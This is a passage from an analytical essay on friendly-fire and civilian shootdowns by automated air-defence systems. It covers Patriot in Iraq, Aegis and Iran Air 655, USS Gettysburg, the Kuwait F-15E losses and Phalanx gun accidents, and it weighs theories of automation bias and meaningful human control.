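In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked how a crew could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley thinks no one should expect this of a crew. Sustained watching is hard mental work, and people do it badly when nothing unusual happens for hours. Automation gives crews less to do from moment to moment, but it also adds components, each with its own status to monitor.

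A long run of correct results makes the problem worse. Suppose the software misclassifies one friendly track in 1,000. A trainee who watches 200 friendly tracks has an 82 per cent chance (0.999^200) of never seeing a mistake, and will reasonably conclude that the screen is right. Psychologists call this habit automation bias. Operators rely on the machine more than its record justifies, so they check its recommendations less and accept them. The habit was official in Patriot units, where Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

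Operators who seldom run an engagement themselves also lose the skill. They become slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene are the hardest to rehearse.

Patriot's automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing. It had few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where an operator could influence the engagement logic while it ran. An operator who doubted one classification could not easily make the system treat that track more cautiously while it continued to process the rest.

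To prevent a wrong shot, a supervising crew has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. Suppose each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time once the one before it has succeeded. The crew then stops about 34 wrong shots in 100 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If poor training cuts the chance of understanding the problem to 10 per cent, the crew stops only about five in 100, so the weapon fires almost as many wrong shots as it would with no crew. These invented numbers illustrate Hawley's best-known claim, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley says that no one ever defined the phrase clearly, and that developers and users were content to meet the requirement with "a warm body at the system's control station".

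His evidence comes from decades of observation and his reading of others' research. He gives no measured rates of missed alarms or wrongly accepted recommendations among Patriot crews, so his account supports the direction of these effects better than their size. He also recognises the opposite mistake, in which operators distrust the machine, keep interfering and may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

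How much a better crew could have done in 2003 depends partly on how long it had. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, whereas the British inquiry said it had about a minute. Ten seconds is hardly enough time to question a classification, but a minute might be enough for people who have practised doing so.

The army's board of inquiry criticised the Patriot crews' training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at battery and battalion level. Hawley argues that such drills make a crew brittle in the same way as the software. Both perform well on the cases someone wrote down for them, so the crew is least able to help when the software performs badly.

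### What the army changed after 2003

Hawley considers the army's acceptance that the system is not always right the most important change. The army added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions. Instructors began to cover incidents like those in Iraq and taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. The Air Force kept its authority over every Patriot shot, a restriction still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one.

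The first big trial of the reforms came in 2006 and 2007, when the army tested Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software upgrade it had designed partly to fix the faults seen in Iraq. The test also included a new battalion-level fire coordination centre, meant to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a team with a wider view of the air traffic. Hawley, whose group evaluated the human side of the test, reports that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links.

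The trial could not establish whether the software or the crews were at fault. The test unit's preparation had fallen behind, and planners rewrote parts of the script to avoid tasks the soldiers could not do. Hawley calls such a test hollow. Removing difficult events from the script is especially damaging when a weapon's main weakness is handling the unexpected.

The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, reached a compatible conclusion in its 2007 review, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. For some operations, PDB-6 required more expertise than the army's training standard provided. The office also noted that the army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. In Iraq, several batteries had reported the same supposed missile before the F/A-18 was lost, and a test with one battery cannot reproduce that.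 The army also had not yet carried out an earlier recommendation to model IFF in its simulators.

Hawley describes pressure to approve PDB-6 anyway, on the promise of later fixes. Part of the reason was bureaucratic. When a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme's managers had to produce a repair plan, which the army's independent evaluator tracked. The evaluator believed it had no authority to demand similar plans from the commands responsible for training, so training problems, unlike hardware faults, had no one assigned to fix them and no deadline.

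DOT&E's *Patriot* (2013) reports that training was still inadequate for complex engagements in a test of PDB-7 that ran from May 2012 to January 2013, as it had been in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. The army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. DOT&E was also still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, which in 2007 it had expected to take place that December. Patriot's software had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile a decade earlier. Another recommendation still open was to launch test targets without announcing them, so that crews would not know when to expect them.

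Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced something they had neither seen nor trained for. He gives no counts, so his account does not show whether such incidents had become rarer.

The army has since changed the software again. According to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system*, the PDB-8 upgrade was meant to make Patriot better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and easier to operate. DOT&E lists a recent report on a user test of the next version, PDB-8.1, but the list gives no results. The army is also joining its air defence sensors and weapons into one network, and in fiscal 2024 DOT&E was still asking it to finish correcting deficiencies from a classified 2023 test report and to demonstrate the corrections. None of this shows how well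 a Patriot crew in 2025 or 2026 would handle a false missile track. The findings of 2013 and 2017 concern older software and other soldiers, but they are a reason to want results from an unscripted test before assuming the problem is gone.

### Normal accidents, reliable organisations and late feedback

Researchers disagree about why organisations fail to prevent kinds of accident they already know about. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways no one expects, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. An organisation needs central authority and quick, fixed responses to manage tight coupling, but it also needs people on the spot who understand the system and are free to improvise when its complexity causes problems. Perrow called the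 resulting accidents normal because an organisation cannot fully provide both.

Other scholars studied places that seem to avoid such accidents, including aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations. Their members stay wary even when all is well, study small failures and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. On this view, training and culture can prevent most accidents.

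Ding thinks both schools start too late, after the armed forces already have the machine. He blames the "waterfall" model of software development, in which officials set the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test in sequence. Soldiers first use the system near the end, when changing its basic design is too expensive. The result may be a confusing display, a hazard that nobody discovers before the war, or a known hazard that is too expensive to fix.

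| Explanation | What it predicts | Support from Patriot | Precautions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | New interactions between parts defeat even competent people | False missile tracks before the loss of the F/A-18 | Fewer automatic links, more time before firing, limits on automatic mode |
| High-reliability organisations | Small mistakes grow where crews lack experience or freedom to question | Rote drills and inexperienced crews | Longer tours, difficult training cases, authority to doubt the screen |
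| Late user feedback (Ding) | Predictable faults persist because users see the system too late | Misclassification that tests had revealed before the war | Operators involved from the first designs, prototypes that developers revise |

Ding's evidence on Patriot begins with the software modernisation contract that Raytheon won in 1985. He draws on interviews, Hawley's work and a finding by Congress's auditors that the army had gone ahead with production in earlier rounds of development despite major problems in tests. His clearest example is the opposite kind of error, in which Patriot let a missile through. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews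 to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews would probably have changed their minds.

The two shootdowns fit different theories. Ding concedes that the F/A-18 is the better case for Perrow, because Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create a false ballistic missile track, which would have been hard to discover during development. The Tornado is a poor case for Perrow, since testers had seen that kind of misclassification before, although an error can be foreseen and still be inevitable.

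Ding argues, against the high-reliability school, that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications. That is probably true of an isolated crew with seconds to decide. But if Riggs's sources are right about the battery that held fire on the second F/A-18, a crew's judgement did matter when the crew had time. Ding also points out that much of the school's evidence comes from operations in which safety did not have to compete with other goals, such as flying from a carrier outside combat. A missile battery has to weigh safety against other goals, because holding fire can also lead to deaths.

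To give his own theory a hard test, Ding chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the two older theories. He studied three, including the shooting down of Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose touch-screen steering the navy had acquired without consulting its own experts on human factors. For contrast, he added a success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When a planning tool had trouble handling the number of flights, Kessel Run, the US Air Force unit that had built it in short cycles with constant advice from users, repaired it within 12 hours.

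Kabul is weak evidence for a claim about weapons. Ding acknowledges that the 17-day operation is a short record and that a failure there would have had different consequences, such as an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it. All four of his cases are American, and he does not compare accident rates between systems built in the two ways. His Patriot evidence also relies heavily on Hawley, whose account supports all three explanations and so does little to help choose between them. Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, says that Patriot units did not and still do not qualify as high-reliability organisations, and blames an "irreversible waterfall" in development.

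These explanations are also compatible. Ding himself says that poor development can produce the complexity Perrow worried about and can keep a good unit from becoming reliable. The remedies conflict more. Frequent software revisions let developers act on what crews tell them, but each revision also gives crews something new to learn, and the army's training already lagged behind its software in the PDB-6 test. A longer delay before firing gives a skilled crew time to think, but it also makes the intercept later.

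Hawley's recommendations draw on more than one theory. He wants crews to accept that the machine is fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and get long, hands-on training with difficult cases. He also wants developers to try prototypes with expert operators while the design can still change. He wants the army to keep automatic operation, which he considers necessary against a mass missile attack.

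### A failure of command

McCarthy's thesis on the Tornado uses a method devised by his supervisor, Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works. The analyst lists the dangerous conditions, works out which limits would have prevented them, and asks why each level of command did not enforce those limits. McCarthy worked mainly from the published British and American summaries, so his thesis adds interpretation but few new facts.

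McCarthy lists the same physical causes as the British board, but he assigns much more responsibility to the headquarters above the crew. He writes that battalion headquarters could have used the radio relay to tell the battery to narrow its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and that the crew could have typed in the new values by hand. If so, the software was already adjustable and the failure lay in how the army used it. That would count against Ding's suggestion that closer work with users might have led designers to make the criteria adaptable to local threats. However, McCarthy cites no source for the claim, and a crew trained to trust the system's classifications might not have thought of changing the criteria.

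The land and air commands had liaison staff in each other's headquarters but did not coordinate well enough to keep aircraft and batteries apart. During the Tornado's mission, nobody reported that it was not answering IFF challenges. McCarthy recommends that someone who did not load the codes check them, because a ground crew that tests an aircraft with the codes it has just entered will not discover that they are wrong.

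He also points out that commanders chose to let the battery operate without a data link because there were troops at Camp Doha to protect from Iraqi missiles. He recommends minimum conditions for operating without a link, such as having every IFF mode working. A battery that failed to meet them would have to stay out of action until it did, which would leave the troops without its protection.

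## Aegis and human-approved fire: Iran Air 655, USS Gettysburg and Kuwait

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not always prevent errors like Patriot's. Officers on US Navy Aegis ships have approved missile shots at an airliner and at the navy's own jets. Aegis connects a ship's main radar, computers and missiles. In the combat information centre, operators follow tracks on consoles and report over headsets to the captain and senior officers.

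### What an Aegis crew decides in advance

Aegis crews give the system written rules, which the navy calls doctrine, and switch them on or off as conditions change. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists several that were active on the cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner. Under one rule, the system sent an IFF challenge once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. Another applied the label "assumed enemy" to any unidentified aircraft at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Others alerted an operator to aircraft approaching at 45 to 55 miles, and again at 15 to 30 miles.

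These rules gave the computer narrow tasks. Only the Vincennes's captain and tactical action officer could release weapons, and operators had to assign a guidance radar and select a missile by hand. One of the ship's two close-range guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, much like Patriot's automatic mode with launchers on standby. For attacks too fast for people to handle, crews can also let Aegis carry out a missile engagement without further approval, but the Vincennes's crew fired its missiles by hand.

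The ship's crew was also applying written rules. The American command in the Gulf had ordered its ships to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner never exceeded 400 knots or 14,000 feet, so it was far outside the computer's rule for fast, high-flying enemies, but the order covered it from takeoff.

### Iran Air 655: the recording and the reports

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. The year before, Iraq had attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake, after which commanders received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait for the first shot. On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes entered Iranian waters while fighting Iranian gunboats. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft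 also used. About seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched, which killed all of the roughly 290 people on board.

Aegis had recorded the flight second by second, so investigators could compare the tapes with the crew's reports and testimony.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Only a Mode III code, a type that civil and military aircraft both use | A Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
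| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending as it came closer, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | Rising gradually to about 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre | Veering into an attack position |

The F-14 report probably came from a separate IFF panel. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the panel's range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds he kept receiving replies from around the airport. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had sent the Mode II code and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the ship. The main computer, which matches replies to tracks, never attached that code to Flight 655. But the operator announced a possible F-14, and his colleagues adopted the label.

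The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the other officers, called out a falling altitude when his own display would have shown a rising one. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously fits the evidence to it. A supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches the recorded altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

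The captain's main adviser on air defence did not check the readout in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he relied on people he had worked with. The large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had trusted their screens too much, officers on the Vincennes trusted one another over a correct readout.

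#### Evidence that fitted an airliner equally well

Much of the other evidence against Flight 655 was accurate but did little to show whether it was hostile. The aircraft was flying almost straight at the Vincennes, but the ship was one mile from the centre line of the airway, so any airliner on that route would have done the same. Rogers thought flying a few miles off the centre line was unusual for an airliner, but the airway was 20 miles wide, and one of the ship's large displays showed it as a single line. The operator responsible for identification checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

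The aircraft's failure to answer warnings was also weak evidence that it was hostile. According to the US Department of Defense investigation, the ship sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, which the navy's briefing said commercial aircraft would not answer. It sent four more on the civilian distress frequency, but the pilot was probably not monitoring it because he was climbing out and talking to controllers. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The procedures also suggested locking on with a fire-control radar to get an aircraft's attention, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects this. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. In June, a British Airways flight had turned as an American warship directed and come close to hitting another airliner.

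Behaving normally would not have shown that the aircraft was harmless either, because the command had warned in its orders that a suicide attacker would probably look normal until the last moment. In the notation from the first section, E covered almost anything that flew from Iran towards an American ship, and an airliner could satisfy very few hold-fire conditions. Investigators thought crews would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but an airliner cannot climb that high within a few minutes of takeoff.

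The crew's training had not dealt with this problem either. In an exercise near the Philippines in May, the Vincennes had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary traffic, which it did mainly by using encrypted Mode 4 replies from friendly aircraft. In the Gulf, neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would have answered in Mode 4.

#### What approval did and did not check

Rogers first heard of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An officer stood up and told him it was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. He gave the order when the aircraft was a little over ten miles away because he believed his missiles would become less effective at closer range.

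The controls also slowed the launch, but the delay was not useful. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times because the officer coordinating air defence had not completed the authorisation sequence. That officer kept pressing buttons in the wrong order, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. The sequence ensured that several people took part, but no step required any of them to compare the reported altitude with the recorded one.

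Senior officers disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either the altitude or the F-14 label was decisive. He wrote that without that label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

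Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also a serious criticism of the rules. If he was right, accurate reports would not have saved the airliner, and neither would a machine that read its data perfectly and followed the same rules. If Aegis had been programmed to fire at any aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, it would have shot down Flight 655 even while correctly recording that the airliner was climbing.

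Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. The investigators proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF panel that follows the selected track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing of operators, and that it disciplined nobody.

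The tapes did much to correct the public record. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the findings with the first account by Crowe, who wrongly said that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. Nobody could make such a comparison for the F/A-18 lost over Iraq in 2003, because the Patriot battalion's recorders were not working.

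### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American jets on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024 while guarding the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two crew members ejected and survived. A second jet narrowly escaped.

The ships had been in the Red Sea for seven days. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, they had launched their first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen only hours before. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, which put more stress on the crews and their equipment. The jet that the Gettysburg destroyed had been refuelling other aircraft and was returning to the carrier, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's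 Eventful Deployment* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that its pilot was descending towards the Truman when he saw the missile rise.

*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the navy's 152-page command investigation. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. The navy's code word for a possible friendly-fire incident is "Bittersweet", but commanders realised what was happening too late to use it. The investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable. Seck attributes it to rapid missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

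The navy's public statement, quoted by Janes, puts more emphasis on people. It cites too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not step in firmly enough to correct a mistake. A press report carried by the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online adds that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team in the combat information centre could not help him regain a good one. Some of the decisions that limited his options had been beyond his control.

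The Gettysburg investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire "was neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Fogarty, by contrast, considered Rogers prudent. The verdicts may differ partly because Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had received and used, while the Gettysburg investigators judged the shots against everything available to the captain. The Vincennes decision looks worse by the Gettysburg standard, because the correct altitude was available on several consoles.

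During or soon after real attacks, both captains approved fire at aircraft that their crews had misidentified. Requiring the captain's approval gave each crew one more chance to catch the error, but the captain depended on the same people and equipment that had produced it.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot the jets down during a battle that included Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Many people assumed ground-based missiles were responsible.

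The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three jets. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the first findings and that Reuters could not verify the account. The account does not necessarily contradict Central Command, since a country's air defences can include its fighters. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), Kuwait accepted responsibility, but a Central Command spokesman would not say whether Kuwaiti planes had been involved, because the investigation was continuing.

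Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. One of the Journal's sources said the Kuwaitis fired after their radar detected the jets coming towards them. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* quotes a former American fighter pilot who found the shootdown perplexing. He said an air defence pilot should first challenge the other aircraft by IFF, and that even a missing reply would not justify firing without signs of hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

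*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reports Congressional Research Service figures that count the three jets as losses to friendly fire. No official investigation has publicly settled who fired or why, and there is no public evidence of an automatic engagement. If the Journal's account is right, a person in a cockpit made the same mistake three times in one encounter. Scharre's argument that people rarely all err in the same way applies to a large force. That variation gives little protection against one person who has misread the situation and has three missiles.

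### Is human control a formality?

Some researchers think air defence operators now have little real control over what they approve. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), published with the British group Drone Wars UK, draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and on well-known failures, including Iran Air 655. In a summary of the study, Bode (2021) says that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control, the term diplomats and campaigners use for control that goes beyond pressing a button.

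Bode and Watts write in the University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* that automation has made human control of particular decisions "essentially meaningless" under some conditions. Operators have very little to do most of the time, but at a critical moment they face an impossibly complex task. They may not understand how the system reached its result or what is happening around them, and they may not have time to think. Bode and Watts worry that air defence practice sets a bad precedent for what counts as acceptable control. They cite a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 countries have air defence systems.

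The Tornado shootdown fits this argument well, since the Patriot crew could not examine the label it acted on. Flight 655 fits it less well. Rogers had little time and a poor picture of the situation, but the F-14 label did not come from Aegis, which, as Crowe pointed out, was never meant to identify aircraft types. People produced the label and acted on it, so their control was far from a formality, although they used it badly.

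The main reply to Bode and Watts is that people also stop bad engagements. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was also tracking Flight 655. Two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular airline flight, and the captain judged it no threat. He considered its course, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and previous experience. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Rogers also held fire at 20 miles, but only for a minute or two.

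Neither captain overruled a machine that had classified the target as hostile. The closest example of someone doing so is the Patriot battery crew that reportedly held fire on the second F/A-18, but that account relies on anonymous soldiers. Petrov's case is better documented, but he had no weapon to fire. These examples are consistent with the claim that human control becomes meaningless under some conditions, but they are too few to show how common those conditions are.

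An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, agrees that human control can be an illusion, but argues that insisting on it distracts from other ways to make weapons safer and that a person sometimes makes a system work less well. One of its examples is a ship defending itself in autonomous mode at speeds no person can match. The argument is strong when the incoming object is plainly a missile. It is much weaker for Flight 655, because the ship had tracked the aircraft for seven minutes and the hard part was telling an airliner from a fighter.

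### Why accident reports cannot settle the comparison

Accident reports describe wrong shots in detail, but they rarely count the wrong shots that people prevented. Let a be the number of times a system wrongly marks a friendly or civilian aircraft as a target, s the share of these errors that crews stop, and b the number of wrong shots that people start on their own. Then

accidents = a × (1 − s) + b.

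Investigators know the total, but usually not a or s. The table uses three hypothetical forces, each with six accidents, to show how much this matters. Its last column assumes that a system without a crew would fire at everything it wrongly marked.

| | System errors (a) | Share stopped by crews (s) | Wrong shots started by people (b) | Accidents with crews | Accidents without crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
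| Force A | 60 | 90% | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Force B | 6 | 0% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Force C | 0 | None to stop | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Removing the crews would be disastrous in Force A, make no difference in Force B and prevent every accident in Force C. Someone with only the six accident reports might be able to recognise Force C, if recordings as good as those from the Vincennes existed. But A and B would look the same, because in both forces every reported accident began with a system error that the crew failed to stop.

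Even b is hard to turn into a rate without knowing how many aircraft the crews judged correctly. In the month before Flight 655, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. The US Department of Defense investigation mentions no shots fired at any of these aircraft. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area of one control centre, in Oman, in one week that July. Crews must have judged most of the traffic harmless without challenging it, and accident reports don't cover those judgements.

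A count of destroyed aircraft also leaves out mistaken shots that miss by luck. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to the report on Ubiratã Online. People and machines tend to face different cases, too. If commanders switch to automatic fire only during heavy missile attacks and leave ambiguous aircraft to people, the people will have more errors on record even if they are better at identification.

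A fair comparison would test crews and software on the same cases, including real attackers, since otherwise a crew that never fired would get a perfect score. Fogarty proposed something similar in 1988, suggesting that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, with the right IFF codes, near simulated attackers. Testers could then run the recorded tracks through the software alone and count the airliners shot at and the attackers missed with and without a crew.

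## Automatic guns: the Phalanx accidents and Lohatlha

The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that many warships carry as their last defence against missiles. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, and one flying at 700 metres per second takes less than three. A person who had to read a screen, decide and press a button might use up all of that time, so crews can put the gun in an automatic mode, much like Patriot's. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), the gun can fire two seconds after it detects a target.

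The Phalanx's gun, radar and computer share one swivelling mount, which needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water. The gun can therefore keep working after damage elsewhere on the ship, but the computer relies only on readings from its own radar.

### How Phalanx selects a target

Public descriptions of the Phalanx omit the exact thresholds but agree on the outline. A search antenna measures an object's range, bearing, speed, heading and altitude. The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between minimum and maximum limits that operators can adjust. If the object passes these tests, the mount turns towards it, and a second, more precise antenna takes over at a range of about eight kilometres. At around two kilometres, the gun either fires by itself or recommends fire to an operator,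 depending on the mode. While it fires, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim until the bullets meet the target.

The test of whether an object could still hit the ship is broad, because it covers objects that are not heading for the ship at all. The real calculation is not public, but a simplified version shows the effect. An object at range R, flying at speed v on a heading θ degrees off the line to the ship, will pass the ship at a distance of R sin θ after a time t = R cos θ / v. If it can accelerate sideways at a, it can shift its path by about ½at² in that time. It counts as a threat if

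½at² ≥ R sin θ.

Suppose the object is 4,000 metres away and flying at 250 metres per second, 10 degrees off the line. On its present course it will miss by about 695 metres. But it has almost 16 seconds to turn, and a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared would shift its path by about 1,240 metres in that time, so the computer would treat it as a threat. At 45 degrees off the line, the object would miss by about 2,830 metres and could shift its path by only about 640 metres, so the computer would ignore it.

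Motion is probably a more reliable way to identify missiles for Phalanx than it was for Patriot in 2003, since few other things fly low and fast straight at a warship. But the Phalanx engagement rule has no exception for friendly aircraft. The gun does not use IFF, so a working transponder does not protect an aircraft from being fired on.

The radar readings also leave out whatever is behind the target. Bullets from early versions of the gun were effective to about 1,500 metres but could travel about 5,500, so the area where a bullet could land was nearly 14 times the area in which the gun could reliably hit anything. The land version, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight, because people may live under its line of fire. At sea, crews have to know where other ships are.

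### El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989

On 11 October 1989 the American amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. (Some later accounts give the date as 13 October, when newspapers carried the story.) Projectiles or fragments from the El Paso's Phalanx struck the Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The navy at first said only that unidentified objects from the gun had hit the two men. In the now-standard account, the gun hit its target, an unmanned drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea, and those rounds carried on into the Iwo Jima's bridge.

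If that account is right, the software applied its rule as written. The falling drone still moved like a threat, and the rule had no condition for a target that the gun had already destroyed. The fall also made the shots more dangerous to other ships, because a gun that follows a falling object lowers its barrels towards the surface.

Wreckage can kill, so setting the gun to stop after the first hit would be too simple a remedy. In February 1983 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim destroyed a drone at close range. The debris bounced off the water into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the gun firing until the remains of the target can no longer reach the ship.

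A better stop condition would predict where the wreck will land. If a drone loses power 50 metres above the sea while flying level at 200 metres per second, it falls for about 3.2 seconds and travels about 640 metres, ignoring air resistance. The gun can stop if the drone was 1,500 metres from the ship, because the wreck will land 860 metres short, but it should go on firing if the drone was 500 metres away. The fall is hard to recognise at first, because after one second the wreck is only about five metres below its old path and looks much like a missile that is still flying. An early Phalanx would fire 50 rounds in that second.

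The people running an exercise can keep other ships safe without such a prediction by keeping them out of the gun's range on every bearing to which it might turn, including those outside the planned direction of fire. The published accounts do not record whether anyone on the El Paso tried to stop the gun, or any later change to its rule. The crew has little chance to intervene in a burst that lasts a second or two, so the ships' positions at the start matter more.

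### Jarrett and Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired a short burst that hit the battleship USS Missouri two to three miles away. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* covers the case in its survey of friendly fire in the war. The Missouri had fired chaff as a decoy for radar-guided missiles, and the Jarrett's gun, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Most were nearly spent and only left dents, but one pierced thin metal and passed through a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

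Accounts differ on whether the ships were under real attack when the gun fired. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the burst came during an attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places the burst that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. In his version, the crew of another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the shore and warned of a probable missile, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri's chaff drifted down between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* describes the morning attack, including the chaff, but does not mention the Jarrett. This fits Parken's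 version, but the account is too brief to confirm it. If Parken is right, the gun did not fire at the real missile, which was out of its range, but did fire later during a false alarm.

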